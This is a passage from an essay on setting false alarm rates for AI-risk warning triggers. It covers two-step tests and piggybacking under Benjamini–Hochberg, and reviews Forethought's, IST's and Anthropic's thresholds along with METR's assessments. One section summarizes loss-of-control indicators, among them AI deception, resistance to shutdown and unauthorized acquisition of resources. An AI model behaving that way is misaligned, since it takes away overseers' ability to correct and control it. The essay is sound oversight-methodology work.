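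Suppose the forty-series team flags every reading with a p-value of 0.05 or less. As calculated at the start, that gives about 24 false flags and 1.6 true ones a year. The team then tests each flagged series again on the next month's reading, at 0.10/24, or 0.0042. The second test can be one-sided because the first flag fixed the direction. The expected number of false warnings is 0.10 a year, the same as when the team tests all 480 readings once at 0.0002.

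If the break lasts, the two-step rule catches it within two months 45% of the time, compared with 33% for two single-reading tests at 0.0002. Pooling both readings in one test at 0.0002 would catch it 60% of the time, so the two-step rule is not the most efficient use of the monthly figures. Its advantage is that the second step can use evidence too expensive to collect for all forty series, such as interviews, a controlled trial or a rerun of a benchmark. If the team waits three months after the flag and pools those three readings, the rule catches 79% of lasting breaks.

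The second test needs new data. If the team reused the original p-values and kept the flags at or below 0.0042, about two unchanged series would pass each year, twenty times the intended number. New readings don't help much if forecast errors persist from month to month, because the noise that caused the flag is still there when the team checks it.

AI researchers already do something similar, usually without setting levels. When Anthropic's Mythos model appeared to be ahead of trend in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because it was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. That is a sensible way to treat a first-level flag. Karnofsky's tripwires also come with two kinds of test. Evaluations that take few resources can show that a model is far from a dangerous capability,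 and a harder, more resource-intensive *limit eval* is available for models that do well on them.

### How easy alarms can buy false ones

Under Benjamini–Hochberg, adding series that have obviously broken makes it easier for the others to raise alarms. Suppose the forty series have no real breaks this month and the smallest p-value is 0.02. At a 10% false discovery rate, a lone alarm requires a p-value of 0.0025 or less, so no series raises one. The team then adds nine series that everybody knows have changed, all with p-values near zero. The 0.02 is now the tenth-smallest of 49 p-values, and its threshold is 10 × 0.10/49, or about 0.0204, so that series raises a false alarm.

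In more than half of all months without breaks, at least one of the forty unchanged series would cause a false alarm this way. A report with one false alarm and nine true ones would still meet its 10% limit. But the nine true alarms are already known, so the only new claim in the report would be false.

Somebody can add easy alarms to a dashboard without meaning to, by splitting a well-known change into several series. For example, they might report a jump in AI adoption separately for each size of firm. Online rules have the same weakness, known as piggybacking.

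The team can weight the alarms, in addition to fixing the list of series in advance and fitting a new trend after each known break. If each known break counts as a tenth of an alarm, nine of them count as 0.9, and one false alarm makes up 53% of the weighted total instead of 10% of the unweighted total. The team has to set the weights in advance as well.

The warning function can also put the known breaks in a separate family and correct each family on its own, so that alarms in one don't loosen the alarm threshold in the other. But each family adds its own chance of a false alarm, and if every series is its own family, each gets an ordinary uncorrected test. Limits on FWER and PFER count only false alarms, so true alarms don't loosen the threshold.

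### Triggers for AI, proposed and in use

Several organizations have proposed or adopted triggers for action on AI risk. Three of these triggers have no stated false alarm rate, which shows how far current practice is from choosing an error rate.

#### Forethought's warning sign

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes that a company pause development once AI has doubled the pace of its software progress, unless strong protections are in place. Software progress means getting more capability from the same computing power. The threshold is met when a company makes three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, and AI is plausibly the reason. For a company that used to halve its training requirements every year, that would be an eightfold reduction in 18 months. Companies would check every two months.

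Forethought chose a long window to make a fluke less likely, but doesn't estimate how likely a fluke is. As an invented example, suppose progress in each two-month period averages one unit and varies independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit. Total progress over a window of nine periods then averages 9 units, with a standard deviation of 3. With the trigger at 18 units, an unchanged pace sets it off in 0.13% of checks. If the standard deviation for each period is two units instead of one, this rises to 6.7%.

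When AI is highly likely to be the cause, Forethought accepts a shorter window, with one year's progress in six months. In the same example with a scatter of one unit, the short window gives a false alarm in 4.2% of checks, about thirty times as often as the long window, but it responds faster. If the pace suddenly triples, which is the acceleration Forethought considers dangerous, the short window takes about three months to reach its trigger and the long one about nine. If the pace exactly doubles, the long window has only a 50% chance of triggering at a given check, even after 18 months at the new pace.

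Forethought recognizes that a sudden acceleration could happen too fast for this sign to catch, and adds a second sign based on tests of whether AI can do research tasks on its own. A company that doubts a positive result could pause and run a trial and a survey with a few employees. If it then decides to proceed, it should revisit the decision every month for six months. This two-step design gives better evidence at the second step, and it would be easy to set a significance level for each step.

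#### Warning levels for loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, uses a method borrowed from intelligence agencies. It lists seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI system, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorized acquisition of resources. It also gives a scale from 0 to 5 for how serious the evidence is. Models for the scale include the United Kingdom's terrorism threat levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases.

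The levels depend on the pattern of incidents. Two or more indicators in the same system can point to level 3, and three or more in a single case to level 4. Requiring several indicators at once reduces false alarms, but the scale does not adjust for how many systems people examine. Suppose each indicator has a 5% chance of appearing falsely in a given system, independently of the others. One system then has a 4.4% chance of showing two or more by chance. Among fifty systems, the chance that at least one shows two or more is 90%, and the chance that at least one shows three or more is 17%.

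Errors in real indicators probably aren't independent. One ambiguous transcript might count as deception, scheming and resistance to shutdown, which would make false clusters more common. An organization using the scale could correct for this by recording how many systems it tested and how many showed nothing.

#### Anthropic's research threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a threshold in use in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that doubles the pace of progress, meaning two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes such a doubling or expects one.

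On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, the documentation for its newest model had placed that model below the threshold but described the assessment as uncertain.

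METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had examined the observed evidence shortly before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

This interval excludes 1, so there is good evidence that the pace has changed. But 2 is well inside it, so it's unclear whether the pace has doubled. If the error in the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is a little under 40%. By the break-even rule, acting as if the pace had doubled would then be worthwhile if B is more than about 1.7 times C. A company that waited for 95% confidence would be assuming that a false alarm does 19 times as much harm as a true one prevents.

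The 40% is rough because it doesn't account for the analysis choices behind the estimate. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's policy also uses a somewhat different baseline. Other series have been slower to show a change. IFP, a US think tank, noted in 2026 that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August, although Anthropic's own did. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

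A sharp cutoff makes little sense with this much uncertainty. Zinner reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

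Allowing expected progress to count is a reasonable answer to detection delay. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it occurred. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. As Zinner points out, the filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Without a number and a date, nobody will be able to tell later whether this alarm was true. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

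### Checking the rule before and after

#### Simulate a world without breaks

The most useful check is to run the whole procedure, before monitoring starts, on artificial histories in which nothing changes and count the alarms. The whole procedure includes steps that are easy to forget, such as fitting the trend, retiring benchmarks and restarting a series after an alarm. With 1,000 histories, the team can measure a false alarm rate of 10% to within about two percentage points.

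The simulated series should share the features of the real ones, including shared noise, persistent forecast errors and uneven release dates. Epoch AI warns that more frequent model releases can by themselves look like faster progress, and it prepared one version of its data to avoid this. The simulation should therefore include busy and quiet release periods with the same underlying pace of progress. Adding breaks of known size to a second set of simulated histories will show how many breaks the rule misses and how late it detects the rest.

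#### Log every test

The log should contain every test, including those that raised no alarm. For each test, the team records the date, data version, forecast, p-value or e-value, and test level. The team also records any changes to the rule. These should apply only to later readings.

An example from 2026 shows why the log should record the choice of break date. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* looks for an acceleration in a capabilities index around the release of Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points, or 4.28-fold. A trigger set at a doubling would go off only with the later break. Forecasting AI Futures published both results. A team that recorded only the second would make the evidence for its alarm look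 far stronger than it was.

#### Settle each alarm later

When an alarm goes off, the team should write down what would make it true and when they will decide. For chip sales, the test might be average growth above a stated rate over the next four quarters. Without that record, an analyst who wants the alarm to be true can usually find some later reading that supports it. Some alarms will stay undecided, and the team should report them as such. If 2 of 20 alarms were false and 3 are undecided, between 10% and 25% of the alarms were false.

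Even a fully settled record is weak evidence for years. With 2 false alarms in 20, the 95% interval for the true share of false alarms runs from about 1% to 32%, assuming the alarms are independent. At about 3.3 alarms a year, the rate in the first row of the break-even table, the team needs six years to collect 20. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points on either side would take roughly 140 alarms, which would take more than 40 years to collect at the same rate.

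The record also doesn't measure FDR directly, because it leaves out periods without alarms, which count as zero in the FDR. The simulations are a better test of whether the rule keeps the FDR within its limit. The log is more useful for estimating how often an alarm of a given strength is true, which is the p the team needs for the break-even rule.

The team should also log missed breaks, because a rule that never gives a false alarm may be too strict to give any alarm at all. Once a year, the team can review each series using the later data and list the breaks that raised no alarm.
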